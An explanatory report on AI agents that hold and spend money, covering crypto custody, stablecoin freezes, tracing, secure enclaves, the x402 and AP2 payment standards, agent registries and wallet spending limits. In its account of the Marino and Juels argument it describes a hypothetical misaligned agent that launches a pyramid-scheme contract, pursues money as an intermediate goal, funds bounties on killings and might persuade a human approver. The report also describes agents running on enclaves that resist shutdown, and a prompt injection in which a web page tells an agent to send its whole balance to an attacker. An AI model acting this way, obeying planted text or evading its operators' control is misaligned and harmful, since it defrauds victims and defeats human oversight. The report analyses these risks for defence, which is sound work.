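# AI agents that hold money and form organisations: crypto, bank accounts and the risks to human control

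## How software can hold and spend money

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses software tools to plan and carry out actions, unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers questions. Developers have given agents tools for moving money, including payment cards, access to bank accounts and, most freely, crypto. Crypto consists of digital assets recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared across many computers so that no single party can easily alter it. Agents now pay for services, issue tokens and manage balances, and a few companies say their agents have set up firms. Where the money is held considerably affects how well people can stop an agent, trace it, undo its actions or hold someone responsible.

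A bank opens an account for a person or firm whose identity it has checked. It knows whom to contact about the account, and it can refuse a payment, freeze the balance or close the account. Software cannot be the customer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that before an agent could take part in regulated finance in its own right, it would need to go through account opening and identity checks, and someone would have to decide who is liable for it. In practice, the legal party is still a person or institution, and the agent acts on their behalf.

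A blockchain address has no customer behind it in this sense. On Ethereum, a blockchain that can also run programs, software makes an account by generating a random number of 64 hexadecimal digits, called the private key, and calculating a public address from it. Nobody can work out the key from the address. *Ethereum accounts*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, explains that opening an account costs nothing and that anyone with the private key controls it. Coins are only entries on the ledger, so strictly speaking people hold keys. A wallet is the software or service that keeps private keys and signs payments with them. Self-custody means holding the key oneself instead of leaving it with a company.

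*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) calls the private key a bearer asset. Like a banknote, it can be used by anyone who has it. A company that runs an ordinary web service, by contrast, can withdraw access it has granted. If a developer, the developer's business partner and an agent each have a copy of the same key, all three can spend the money, and the ledger doesn't show which of them did. An agent said to "own" a wallet may therefore not be the only one able to spend from it.

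### One payment of ten dollars

Suppose an agent needs a weather dataset that costs 10 dollars. It holds USDC, a stablecoin (a token meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency). The American company Circle issues USDC and keeps reserves to back it. The agent uses Base, a network built on Ethereum that began at the crypto exchange Coinbase.

To start the payment, the language model compares offers, chooses one and writes a text request for its wallet tool to send 10 USDC to the seller's address. The payment is easy to stop at this stage. The operator (the person or firm that runs the agent) can make the software wait for a human's approval or cap the agent's spending, and the company that supplies the language model can cut off service.

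Next the wallet software turns the request into a transaction. USDC balances are stored in a program on the blockchain, so the transaction goes to that program rather than to the seller. It contains a short code for "transfer", the seller's address, the amount, the highest fee the sender will pay and a counter that prevents anyone from replaying it. The wallet signs the transaction with the private key, and any computer on the network can then confirm that the key's holder authorised it. A company that holds the key can refuse to sign, but if the agent's own software holds it, nothing checks the agent's decision before signing unless the operator has added a check. Human approval at this point is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the contents are a string of hexadecimal digits and the person approving them may not know what they do. The Ethereum page *Transactions* warns of this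 "blind signing". Newer wallets translate the digits into plain language before asking for approval.

The wallet then broadcasts the signed message. On Ethereum itself, the payment would join a pool of waiting transactions. Validators, the computers that add new blocks to the ledger, choose transactions from this pool, and if one skipped the payment, another could still include it. Base is more centralised because it has a single active sequencer, the machine that receives transactions and puts them in order. Base's *Terms of Service* reserve the right to bar particular wallet addresses from using the sequencer. Whoever runs the sequencer can therefore block the ten-dollar payment, though this may only delay it, because users can also submit transactions through contracts on Ethereum.

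A fault in the sequencer stops transactions for every user. The Block's *Base suffers second mainnet stall in two days* (2026) reports that Base stalled on two consecutive days in June 2026, for about two hours and then for about forty minutes. Balances survive such a failure, as The Defiant's *Base resumes block production* explains, but payments are delayed.

Once the sequencer has accepted the transaction, the network runs the USDC program. The program checks that neither address is on Circle's list of blocked addresses and that the agent has enough money, then lowers the agent's balance by ten and raises the recipient's by ten. Circle could have prevented this only by blocking one of the addresses beforehand, which it would have had little reason to do.

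Settlement happens in stages. According to Base's *Transaction Finality*, the payment is in a block after roughly 200 milliseconds. A batch that includes it reaches Ethereum after about two minutes, and after about twenty minutes a reversal is practically impossible. Even the first stage is nearly final, since fewer than 0.00000002% of Base's transactions have ever dropped out of the order in which the network first placed them. An operator who gets an alert one second after the payment is already too late to cancel the transfer, though the seller can choose to return the money and Circle can freeze it at its new address.

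Bank and card payments differ from cryptocurrency payments mainly in how easily they can be reversed. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, Marino and Juels (2025) note that ordinary financial institutions can often reverse a transaction, such as one sent to the wrong recipient. They think this difference makes new kinds of harm possible.

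### Programs that hold money

The USDC program is a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that can hold assets and pay them out by its own rules. A smart contract has an address but no private key, so only its code can move the assets it holds. Money that code can control in this way is called programmable money.

A simple escrow shows the use of it. The agent does not trust the data seller, and the seller does not trust the agent. The agent therefore pays its 10 USDC into a contract with two rules: if the buyer confirms delivery, the seller gets the money, and if seven days pass without a confirmation, the buyer can take it back. Neither side can grab the money early, and nor can the programmer who wrote the contract. (The refund does not happen by itself, though. A contract runs only when a transaction calls it, so on the eighth day somebody has to ask.)

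A dishonest buyer can take the data, say nothing and collect the refund. To prevent this, the contract needs some other evidence of delivery. A blockchain can't access outside information by itself, so designers add an oracle, a service that supplies a smart contract with data about events elsewhere. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that an oracle can guarantee that data came from a particular website, but not that the website was right. The contract therefore pays if the delivery log records a file as sent, even if the file was empty.

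Nobody can change the escrow's code once it is on the blockchain, but its programmer may have included an emergency stop beforehand. Without one, only Circle could halt the escrow, by blocking the contract's address, and then neither party could get the money.

A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that uses smart contracts to manage its funds and votes. Typically, members hold tokens, someone proposes a payment, and the members vote by signing transactions. If the proposal passes, the contract releases the money without needing a treasurer. Since voting requires only a token and a signature, an AI agent can vote as easily as a person can. However, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, observes that many financial services built from smart contracts are decentralised in name only, and that a few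 people often keep effective control.

### What a freeze can and cannot do

Most stablecoins have an issuer with some control over them. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) valued the stablecoin market at 316 billion dollars in October 2025, with 95% of it in coins backed by ordinary currency. Issuers of these coins can write a deny-list into the token's contract, which then rejects any transfer to or from a listed address. The issuer does not need to know who is behind the address, so the deny-list works just as well when nobody can tell whether a person or a program is spending the money. It may be the only outside control left over an agent that has its own key.

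Issuers differ in how readily they block addresses. Circle states in its access denial policy that it blocks an address only to comply with the law or a legal order, or to counter a threat to the coin's security. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, also grants some police requests that come without a court order. Waiting for a court order can give the holder time to move the money, since a transfer takes only seconds.

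Freezing stolen coins does not by itself return the money to the victim. *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes the case of a Wisconsin man who lost about 381,000 USDC to a fraudster. In August 2025 a court ordered Circle to freeze the coins, and it did so immediately. In December a judge ordered Circle to cancel them and issue the same amount to the county sheriff. Circle replied that it was technically unable to do so, and prosecutors filed a criminal complaint. An outside expert told ICIJ that Circle could simply update its code. Tether's contract does allow the company to destroy coins in someone else's wallet, and Tether told ICIJ that it had reissued 1.1 billion dollars' worth after crimes. Destroying and reissuing coins is the closest that stablecoins come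 to reversing a payment, and it depends on the coin's software and the company's willingness to act.

Freezes can also affect the wrong people. The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* reports that Circle blocked 16 wallets belonging to apparently unrelated businesses because of a sealed civil case in New York, then released one holding about 131,000 USDC after protests. Some coins have no freeze function. FATF names DAI, a dollar stablecoin, as one of these, and suggests that freezes of USDT may be pushing sanctioned Iranian users towards it. An agent or its operator could also switch to DAI to avoid a freeze.

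### Where names enter the record

People change ordinary money into crypto at an on-ramp and back at an off-ramp. Both are usually exchanges. Regulated exchanges must carry out "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which means establishing who the customer is, comparing the name with sanctions lists and reporting suspicious activity. Issuers do the same for customers who buy coins directly from them or redeem them. When one self-custody wallet pays another, no regulated firm takes part, so no one is responsible for checking identities or reporting suspicious activity.

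The payments are still public, so investigators can try to trace them to a person. If the operator bought the agent's first USDC on an exchange, the ledger shows a transfer from the exchange to the agent's address, and the exchange has the operator's name and probably a passport scan. If the agent earned its money from other unidentified addresses, there is no such link to a person, at least until it needs dollars in a bank. It may never need them, because some sellers of computing power accept stablecoins. FATF wants governments to watch for purchases like these, which rely little on the traditional on-ramps and off-ramps. Marino and Juels add that people already avoid the checks by using lax exchanges and mixers, which are services that obscure the link between payer and payee.

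### Keys that no person has

In all the arrangements so far, somebody could have copied the agent's key. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is meant to prevent this. It is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The agent's software starts inside the enclave, generates a random private key there and releases only the address. The enclave can also issue a certificate that identifies the program it is running, so outsiders can check that the program contains no command to hand over the key.

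The machine's owner can still switch it off, which stops the agent but doesn't give the owner the money. The money stays at its address until another enclave with a copy of the key starts up, or permanently if none exists. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network made up of enclaves. The partnership lets developers spread an agent across machines that no single party runs.

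How much independence this gives an agent depends on details that announcements tend to leave out. A developer who has kept the right to update the program can install a version that reveals the key. Allen and colleagues attach important caveats to the claim that the hardware keeps secrets. The language model also often runs outside the enclave, on the servers of a company that can refuse access.

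No arrangement of keys protects an agent from bad instructions. In a prompt injection, someone plants text for an agent to read and mistake for an instruction. A web page about weather data might contain an instruction, hidden from human visitors, for any AI reading it to send its whole balance to a certain address. A language model receives its operator's orders and the page's contents as one stream of text, and it sometimes fails to tell them apart. The wallet then signs the payment with a valid signature, and the network can check which key signed it but not why. Allen and colleagues conclude that training models to resist such tricks will not be enough as agents gain access to more systems, and that the surrounding software must also enforce limits.

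### Five ways an agent can have money

The table compares the common arrangements. The entries for the three that use a blockchain are based on a stablecoin that its issuer can freeze, and the parts about the issuer don't apply to ether or DAI.

| Arrangement | Who can freeze the money | Who can reverse a payment | Who can identify the owner | Who can switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated card: the agent pays with a person's or firm's card | The card issuer; the cardholder can cancel the card | Often the card issuer, after a dispute | The card issuer | The operator |
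| Bank account in a firm's name | The bank, on its own decision or a court's order | Often the bank, if it hears in time | The bank, which has checked the firm and the people behind it | The firm, or whoever runs the agent for it |
| Wallet run by a company, which keeps the key | The company; the stablecoin issuer | Nobody, once the payment is final on the blockchain; the company may correct transfers between its own customers | The company, if it checks identities | The operator; the company can also refuse to sign |
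| Self-custody wallet | The stablecoin issuer | Nobody; some issuers can destroy coins and reissue them | Nobody directly; investigators may trace payments to an exchange that knows the customer | Whoever controls the computer it runs on |
| Key sealed in a secure enclave | The stablecoin issuer | Nobody; some issuers can destroy coins and reissue them | Nobody directly; investigators may trace payments to an exchange or to the machine's host | The machine's host; perhaps no single party, if copies run on many hosts |

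Agents often combine several of these methods. For example, a firm with a bank account may buy stablecoins and move them to a self-custody wallet, where the bank's controls no longer apply.

The last column is also more separate from the others than it looks. Deleting an agent from its server leaves its balance in place, and anybody with a copy of the key can still spend it. If someone freezes the balance instead, the program keeps running and can create a new address for free, though a person or another program will then need to pay money into that address.

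## The argument that crypto makes harm by AI harder to stop

Bill Marino of the University of Cambridge and Ari Juels of Cornell Tech argue that access to crypto gives AI agents "categorically new" ways of causing harm, which agents with ordinary bank money do not have. They base this argument on the difficulty of stopping, tracing or reversing crypto payments. Their position paper, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, reports no experiments.

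Some of the argument's premises are about four properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means that no bank or government stands between a holder and the money, so nobody can halt a payment or close an account. Immutability means that nobody can erase a payment or alter a contract once the network has accepted it. Pseudonymity means that the ledger records addresses instead of names. Finally, smart contracts allow trustless transactions, such as an escrow, in which neither side has to rely on the other's honesty.

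The remaining premises are that agents make mistakes, work fast and in large numbers, and may be misaligned, which means pursuing something other than what their developers or users intended. Marino and Juels expect crypto to attract misaligned agents in particular. An agent that its developers reward for a measurable result may find that paying for the result is the quickest way to get it. Money also helps with almost any goal, so an agent may try to acquire it as an intermediate step. Marino and Juels would therefore class access to crypto alone as a "dangerous capability", the term safety researchers use for abilities that suggest a model could do great harm.

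### From one instruction to a pyramid scheme

In the paper's running example, an operator gives an agent some crypto and tells it to increase its holdings however it sees fit, neither asking for fraud nor ruling it out. The agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, in which money from later investors pays the earlier ones, and puts it on a blockchain.

Marino and Juels use the term Autonomy for harm that people cannot stop or undo. Even after somebody exposes the scheme, its code stays on the blockchain. The agent goes on collecting the proceeds if it is still running, and the contract can take money from new victims even if the operator has switched the agent off.

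Anonymity also makes it harder to find out whom to stop. Investigators may not be able to trace the contract's address to the agent, which can then launch another scheme. A program's payments look much like a person's, so it is hard to tell how many frauds on a blockchain are committed by agents, or how much effort the problem deserves.

Automaticity makes it easier for an agent to hire help. A human swindler has to persuade accomplices that they will be paid, but an agent can lock the payment in a contract that releases it when the job is done. In the worst version of the example, the agent bets some of its takings on the deaths of politicians and then posts a reward for killing them, and the reward remains on offer after the agent is gone. Much of the help an agent might buy is more ordinary, and the seller may be honest. Somebody who rents out computing power through a contract may not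 know that the customer is a program or that it is harmful.

### Contracts that pay for crimes

The idea behind Automaticity is older than today's agents. In 2016 Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi described "criminal smart contracts", which offer a reward for a crime and pay it automatically. Criminals have good reason to distrust one another, and they can't sue if they are cheated. A contract largely removes that worry if it visibly holds the reward and its author cannot withdraw it.

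The contract still has to verify that the crime took place, which requires interpreting newspaper reports, a task that a language model can do but a simple program cannot. Allen and colleagues, whose survey Juels co-edited, list as a future risk that an oracle could use a model to judge the reports and pass the verdict to the contract.

Relying on a model also gives defenders a chance to stop the contract, because the model can refuse to answer. To refuse sensibly, it would need to see the contract's code, since a question about a detail in a news story may sound harmless by itself. It would sometimes block innocent contracts and allow criminal ones. Criminals could also set up an oracle with no safeguards, but then both parties would have to trust whoever ran it, which brings back much of the problem the contract was meant to solve.

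### How much money issuers freeze

Of the four properties, sovereignty has the most direct evidence against it. Marino and Juels write that, in general, nobody can freeze a blockchain account, but in a section on opposing views they concede that stablecoin issuers can. Circle can therefore halt the pyramid scheme in their example by blocking the contract's address if the scheme takes USDC, but no company can do this if it takes ether.

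Issuers can freeze funds quickly. On 29 October 2026 hackers robbed the crypto exchange Binance, and the FBI has blamed North Korea. Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in USDT within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) includes Circle's freezes in its total and notes that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers.

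In February 2025, however, North Korea stole about 1.5 billion dollars, mostly in ether, from another exchange, Bybit, and has since laundered most of the money, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory*. Ether has no issuer who could have frozen it.

A robbery of that size is hard to miss, but freezes catch far less of the everyday traffic. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* counts about 3.3 billion dollars in USDT frozen at 7,268 addresses, and 109 million in USDC at 372. If the Binance figures are right, Circle froze roughly seven times that USDC total in a few hours. *StableAML* (2026) cites a much higher USDC total of more than a billion dollars, which may be because the two counts include different things.

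Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026) reports that criminal and sanctioned addresses received at least 154 billion dollars in crypto in 2025, 84% of it in stablecoins. That is about 129 billion dollars in stablecoins in one year, nearly forty times the amount AMLBot found frozen over three years. The ratio exaggerates how much escapes, because the same coin can be counted again each time it reaches another illicit address, whereas a frozen balance is counted once. Even so, most illicit stablecoins appear to escape freezing.

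Money is recovered even less often than it is frozen. Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in all and that about 1.2 billion, or roughly one dollar in six, has gone to victims and police. Criminals at least can't spend the rest.

Delay explains part of the shortfall. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied freezes on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. At least 7.3% of the blocked USDT addresses and 18.7% of the blocked USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. The money left within about four minutes of the freeze in only nine cases. Between roughly three months and one day before the freeze, about 1.55 billion dollars left USDT addresses that Tether later blocked, slightly more than the 1.41 billion it froze. Some of that was probably ordinary spending by people who did not expect a freeze, but the ledger does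 not record motives.

Issuers and investigators are trying to shorten the delay. *AI 쓴 사기 조직, 수익성 4.5배…체이널리시스·트론·테더 DCTF 가동* (채, 2026) reports that Tether, the blockchain network Tron and the analysis firm Chainalysis have formed a task force to block criminal USDT before victims report a loss. But many laundering networks now expect freezes and plan for them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stablecoin Oversight Poses Challenges as Digital Currency Grows*.

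An issuer also has to choose to act. In ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable*, the former prosecutor Erin West condemns Tether for letting large sums pass through an address belonging to Huione, a service that others had flagged for money laundering.

Marino and Juels respond to the objection that issuers can freeze stablecoins by arguing that agents could choose coins with lax controls, and that launderers' continued use of stablecoins suggests the controls have limits. Money and Banking's *A Modified Gresham's Law of Stablecoins* gives this some support. It argues that users who value anonymity drift towards the coin with weaker oversight, which it takes to be Tether's USDT. Tether freezes about thirty times as much as Circle, but the article attributes this mostly to more criminals using USDT.

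The same evidence can also be used against Marino and Juels. Criminals use USDT even though its issuer can freeze it, presumably because a steady price and plenty of buyers are worth the risk. If AI agents make the same choice, the issuer will still be able to freeze their money. The practical weakness is then that nobody notices in time or the issuer does nothing, and neither problem comes from the blockchain itself.

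### Finding somebody to hold responsible

Marino and Juels also concede that pseudonymity has gaps, because the ledger is public and off-ramps check identities. Wu and colleagues traced about 4 billion dollars that had left addresses before issuers blocked them. Among the recipients they could identify, exchanges that comply with the rules received the most, 309 million dollars. Mixers and swap services that ask for no identification received 40 million, about 1% of the total. The owners apparently cared more about selling quickly than about hiding. This only partly supports the objection, since the compliant exchanges received less than 8% of the money.

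An agent may also have less need than a human thief to convert crypto into ordinary money, because it can pay for computing power in stablecoins, while a thief will eventually want things like a house or a car. FATF knows of cases in which criminals bought prohibited goods with stablecoins and never cashed out, but it has little data on how common this is.

Tracing stolen money does not necessarily bring it back. Investigators publicly blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft, but the laundering went ahead anyway. Naming a suspect helps most when a court can reach them. Marino and Juels cite the case of a person convicted in New Zealand of running a $1.7 million crypto pyramid scheme. No court can try an AI agent, but in their own example investigators could at least question the operator who told the agent to make money however it saw fit.

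Allen and colleagues consider the harder case in which no human directs the transactions. Under American rules from 2013, businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency count as money transmitters, but people who only use it do not. Later guidance extended the rules to mixing services. That is the basis for prosecuting a developer of Tornado Cash, a mixer made of smart contracts, and the case depends on whether the people who kept the service running were operating a regulated business. If an agent pays for a service, puts it on a blockchain and keeps it running, it is unclear who the operator is, and therefore who the law would apply to.

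### What people can do about a contract they cannot delete

Tornado Cash is also a useful test of immutability, because nobody could alter its core contracts when the US Treasury sanctioned the mixer in August 2022. The code kept running, but *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that use of it on Ethereum fell dramatically. The companies that provide key infrastructure for Ethereum also changed their behaviour. A pyramid scheme is probably more exposed to this kind of pressure than a mixer, because it collapses without new recruits, who have to hear about it somewhere. A website host can take down its page, and wallet software can warn people before they pay.

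Marino and Juels mention other exceptions besides contracts with a built-in emergency stop. Ethereum itself has undone transactions at least once, in 2016, after a theft from an early DAO. Most of the network had to agree to this, and it would be an unlikely response to one agent's fraud.

None of this gets the victims' money back. The claim that crypto payments can't be reversed holds up well once a payment is complete, except where the coins' issuer is able and willing to reissue them.

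### Old crimes with a new perpetrator

Pyramid schemes, money laundering and rewards for crimes all existed on blockchains before AI agents did, so a critic could accept everything Marino and Juels say about crypto and still deny that they have found a new kind of harm. Marino and Juels reply that the new harms come from combining crypto with AI agents, which scale, make mistakes, pursue intermediate goals, and may be misaligned or develop dangerous capabilities.

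Scam groups that use AI are 4.5 times as profitable as others, according to Chainalysis's headline. People run those groups, so the figure concerns AI as a criminal's tool and is little evidence about agents that turn to fraud uninstructed. Marino and Juels acknowledge the view that fears of misalignment are exaggerated and that better training may solve the problem. They call such opposing views reasonable in many cases and don't specifically rebut this one.

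Their answer on novelty is only partly convincing. An agent with a thousand bank accounts would also scale, make mistakes and pursue intermediate goals. Crypto makes enforcement depend more on whether a person holds the key. The police can arrest a human fraudster, a judge can order him to hand over his private key, and the prospect of prison may deter him. If only a program has the key, none of these measures works on the keyholder. This difference arises only if no human has a copy of the key, whereas the paper's title refers to giving agents access to crypto in general.

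The survey by Allen and colleagues lists as a misconception the idea that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. It separates three ideas that people often conflate when they use the word. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Automation only means that a process runs without a human approving each step.

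A wallet by itself lets an agent make payments automatically, but it does not make the agent more intelligent or stop its operator from turning off the server. Banks and card companies can also offer automated payments without a blockchain. Allen and colleagues suggest that blockchain payment systems are distinctive because they can treat a program's transactions like anybody else's and are hard to censor.

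In the pyramid scheme, the agent shows intelligence autonomy by thinking of the fraud, its wallet automates the payments, and the contract has the execution autonomy. What Marino and Juels call Autonomy is therefore at first mainly a danger from what an agent leaves behind, such as the contract. An alert operator can still stop the agent itself, unless it runs on machines that no single party controls. Allen and colleagues call such programs "unstoppable autonomous agents" and treat how to detect and shut them down as an open research question.

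### Proposed remedies

Marino and Juels want developers to test agents before release for a tendency to write fraudulent contracts or disguise payments. The tests should include agents without a wallet, because a capable one may learn to make its own. For agents that handle crypto, they suggest limits on funding and spending, wallets that also require a human's signature, reversible transactions and kill switches in smart contracts. Exchanges and wallet companies could look for patterns typical of agents, and a stablecoin issuer could ask for proof of human approval when a payment seems abnormal, though they note that an agent might talk the human into approving it. Allen and colleagues add circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when its spending suddenly speeds up. They think reputation systems are not enough, since an agent gets a bad reputation only after doing damage.

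Many of these measures work only if whoever builds the agent or writes the contract cooperates. A fraudster would leave out the kill switch, and so might an agent that had decided to commit fraud. Controls at issuers and exchanges work without the wrongdoer's consent, but they exist only because blockchains are less sovereign and less anonymous in practice than the argument's premises suggest. Marino and Juels accept that many of their proposed defences rely on the same gaps between premise and practice that make the harms milder.

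## The x402 payment standard and the limits built into agent wallets

Marino and Juels wanted limits on what agents can spend, and Coinbase already builds such limits into the wallets it offers for agents. How well the limits work depends on how agents pay. The most widely used payment standard is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025 so that software could buy things on the web without an account, a card or a person approving each purchase.

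The name x402 comes from the numbered codes that web servers send in reply to requests, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 402, "Payment Required", dates from the early web, whose designers expected browsers to pay small sums for content, but the idea never caught on. Allen and colleagues attribute this to people not wanting to judge whether each article was worth a few cents, which cheaper payments through crypto did not change. An agent can decide much faster, within rules that its user sets once. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, Coinbase developed x402 with the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, and the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, now looks after it.

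### Buying one query for a cent

Firecrawl, a company that extracts text from web pages, sells single queries through x402 for one cent each, according to *The honest number behind AI agent payments* by the investment firm a16z crypto. Suppose an agent with some USDC on Base wants to buy a query. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes the steps.

The agent first sends an ordinary web request. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price and the address to pay. The agent's wallet then signs a permission to move the money but does not send the money itself. The sample permission in x402's *Exact Scheme* names the payer, the recipient and the amount, which is written as 10,000 and equals one cent because USDC is counted in millionths of a dollar. It also contains a start time, an end time 65 seconds later and a random number that works only once. Nobody who handles the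 permission can raise the amount, redirect the money or collect it twice.

The agent now repeats its request with the permission attached. The server can check the permission itself, but Coinbase recommends using a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator confirms that the signature is valid, that the wallet has enough money and that the 65 seconds have not run out. It also simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed. If these checks pass, the server prepares the page and asks the facilitator to send the transaction to the blockchain. Once the network has confirmed the payment, the server delivers the page and a receipt.

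The seller therefore has the money before the buyer sees the page. A dishonest seller could send a worthless page, and the agent would lose a cent. No person takes part at any stage. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) observes that this leaves no point at which a payment could be held or queued for review.

A facilitator can still refuse to pass a payment on. Coinbase's facilitator declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses, according to *CDP Facilitator*. A facilitator never holds the funds, as Cloudflare notes, so it cannot freeze them. A seller that dislikes its rules can use another facilitator or submit transactions directly, though few alternatives may be in use. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, found that twenty wallets relayed nine in ten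 of the payments it counted on Base, and that a single wallet had funded all twenty. Bitquery could not identify that wallet's owner.

### The fees, compared with a card

The agent in the example pays exactly one cent. Coinbase's facilitator charges sellers nothing for their first 1,000 settlements each month and a tenth of a cent for each one after that, so a seller past the first 1,000 keeps nine tenths of a cent.

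The facilitator pays the network fee, which may be more than it charges. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the network fees for 136.7 million x402 payments on Base at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Bitquery's figures for August 2026 imply about half that per payment. On either estimate, Coinbase's fee would not cover the cost of settling one payment by itself.

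Sellers can avoid most of the cost by batching. The agent signs a voucher for each purchase, the facilitator checks the vouchers without using the blockchain, and the seller later claims payment for thousands of them in one transaction. A thousand one-cent sales would then incur one fee of a tenth of a cent instead of fees totalling a dollar. Circle offers a similar service called Nanopayments, which adds up what its customers owe one another and settles only the differences.

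Card fees make a single one-cent sale unprofitable. At a common American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the seller would pay thirty times the price in fees. Sellers get round this by asking customers to open an account and buy credit. If a customer buys ten dollars' worth, enough for 1,000 one-cent queries, the card fee is 59 cents, or about 0.06 cents per query. That is less than Coinbase charges to settle x402 payments one at a time.

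The saving from x402 is therefore mostly in setting up the relationship between buyer and seller. The sellers that a16z crypto describes, including Firecrawl, also take cards, but x402 lets a customer try the tool once without subscribing. Circle sees a similar split, with cards used for purchases that a consumer starts and stablecoins for payments between machines, according to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*. Cardholders can also dispute a charge, while x402 buyers usually have to rely on the seller's goodwill.

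### A signed record of the user's wishes

Gong argues that after an agent has paid, market participants need to know who authorised the payment, what mandate the agent had, which counterparty it chose and whether the service was delivered. The blockchain record of an x402 payment contains two addresses, an amount and a time. Two other standards are meant to provide more of the information Gong lists.

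Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It works with cards as well as crypto and produces signed records called mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate records what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate records how it pays. Each has a matching receipt, and the parties can use the mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute. A user who will not be present for the purchase can approve an "open" mandate with conditions, such as a maximum price. Software then checks the "closed" mandate for the agent's chosen purchase against those conditions.

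If a user authorises an agent to buy running shoes for up to 120 dollars, the agent cannot use this mandate to buy a 900-dollar watch. But if a shop's page misleads the agent about the quality of a pair, the agent may pay 119 dollars for shoes that fall apart, and every signature will be valid. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) concludes more generally that AP2's signatures protect a transaction from later changes but cannot show that it reflects the user's wishes if someone manipulated the agent beforehand.

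AP2's designers accept this. In their security document, they treat every agent as a potential attacker, say that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, and rely on the conditions in the mandate to limit the damage. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that the conditions help only if a developer fills them in. One of AP2's two sample shopping agents leaves them all out, though it is meant for purchases in which the user confirms the basket.

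Mandates are more useful for assigning responsibility afterwards. If the agent had somehow bought the watch, the mandate would show that it had exceeded its authority. In the case of the shoes, the mandate would show that the agent had done what the user allowed, so the user's dispute would be with the shop.

### Identities and ratings for agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and has been in use since January 2026. It is meant to help an agent judge another agent it hasn't dealt with before paying it. One registry gives each agent an identity and links to a description of its services, a second collects ratings from clients, and a third is for independent checks of an agent's work.

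*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 173,000 registrations on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain up to mid-May 2026. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description listing at least one service. The third registry, which comes closest to answering Gong's question about delivery, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains. Registrations have since multiplied without much improvement in quality. At the end of October, *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, from the data site ASPERN, counted 1.68 million registrations, 12% of them with a readable description.

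The ratings are worse, because an owner who may not rate its own agent can open another address for free and rate the agent from there. Xiong and colleagues put the typical cost of posting a rating at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups of addresses. Without those reviewers, 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base would have no ratings left.

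Better reviewers would solve only part of the problem. An agent with a good record may have been hacked recently, and its owner can sell the identity with the ratings attached. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that a score doesn't limit how much money an agent may risk by trusting it. An agent can follow the standard correctly and still pay a highly rated fraudster.

### Limits in the wallet

None of these standards can detect that an agent has been deceived, so limiting the loss depends largely on the wallet. The x402 specification explicitly excludes the buyer's budget from its scope.

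Coinbase's AgentKit tools let developers add a wallet to an agent. In February 2026 the company also released Agentic Wallets, which let the user cap both single transactions and total spending per session, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Coinbase has another wallet that companies can give to agents on Amazon's cloud service. According to its AWS listing, this wallet adds permissions that expire after a set time and keeps its keys in secure enclaves, where Coinbase cannot read them.

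A wallet can also restrict payments to a list of approved recipients. This defends well against a web page that tells the agent to send its balance to a stranger, but it does not stop an approved seller from overcharging. It also defeats much of the purpose of x402 if the agent is supposed to discover new services. Intermediaries weaken the restriction further, because a list that includes an intermediary does not control which sellers that intermediary pays. Hodge found that many payments for AI services in mid-2026 went through one such intermediary, a "router" that passes payments on to sellers.

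Time limits protect against misuse of permissions that somebody forgot to cancel or that a thief has copied. They are less useful against a fast agent, which can make many payments before even a one-hour permission expires.

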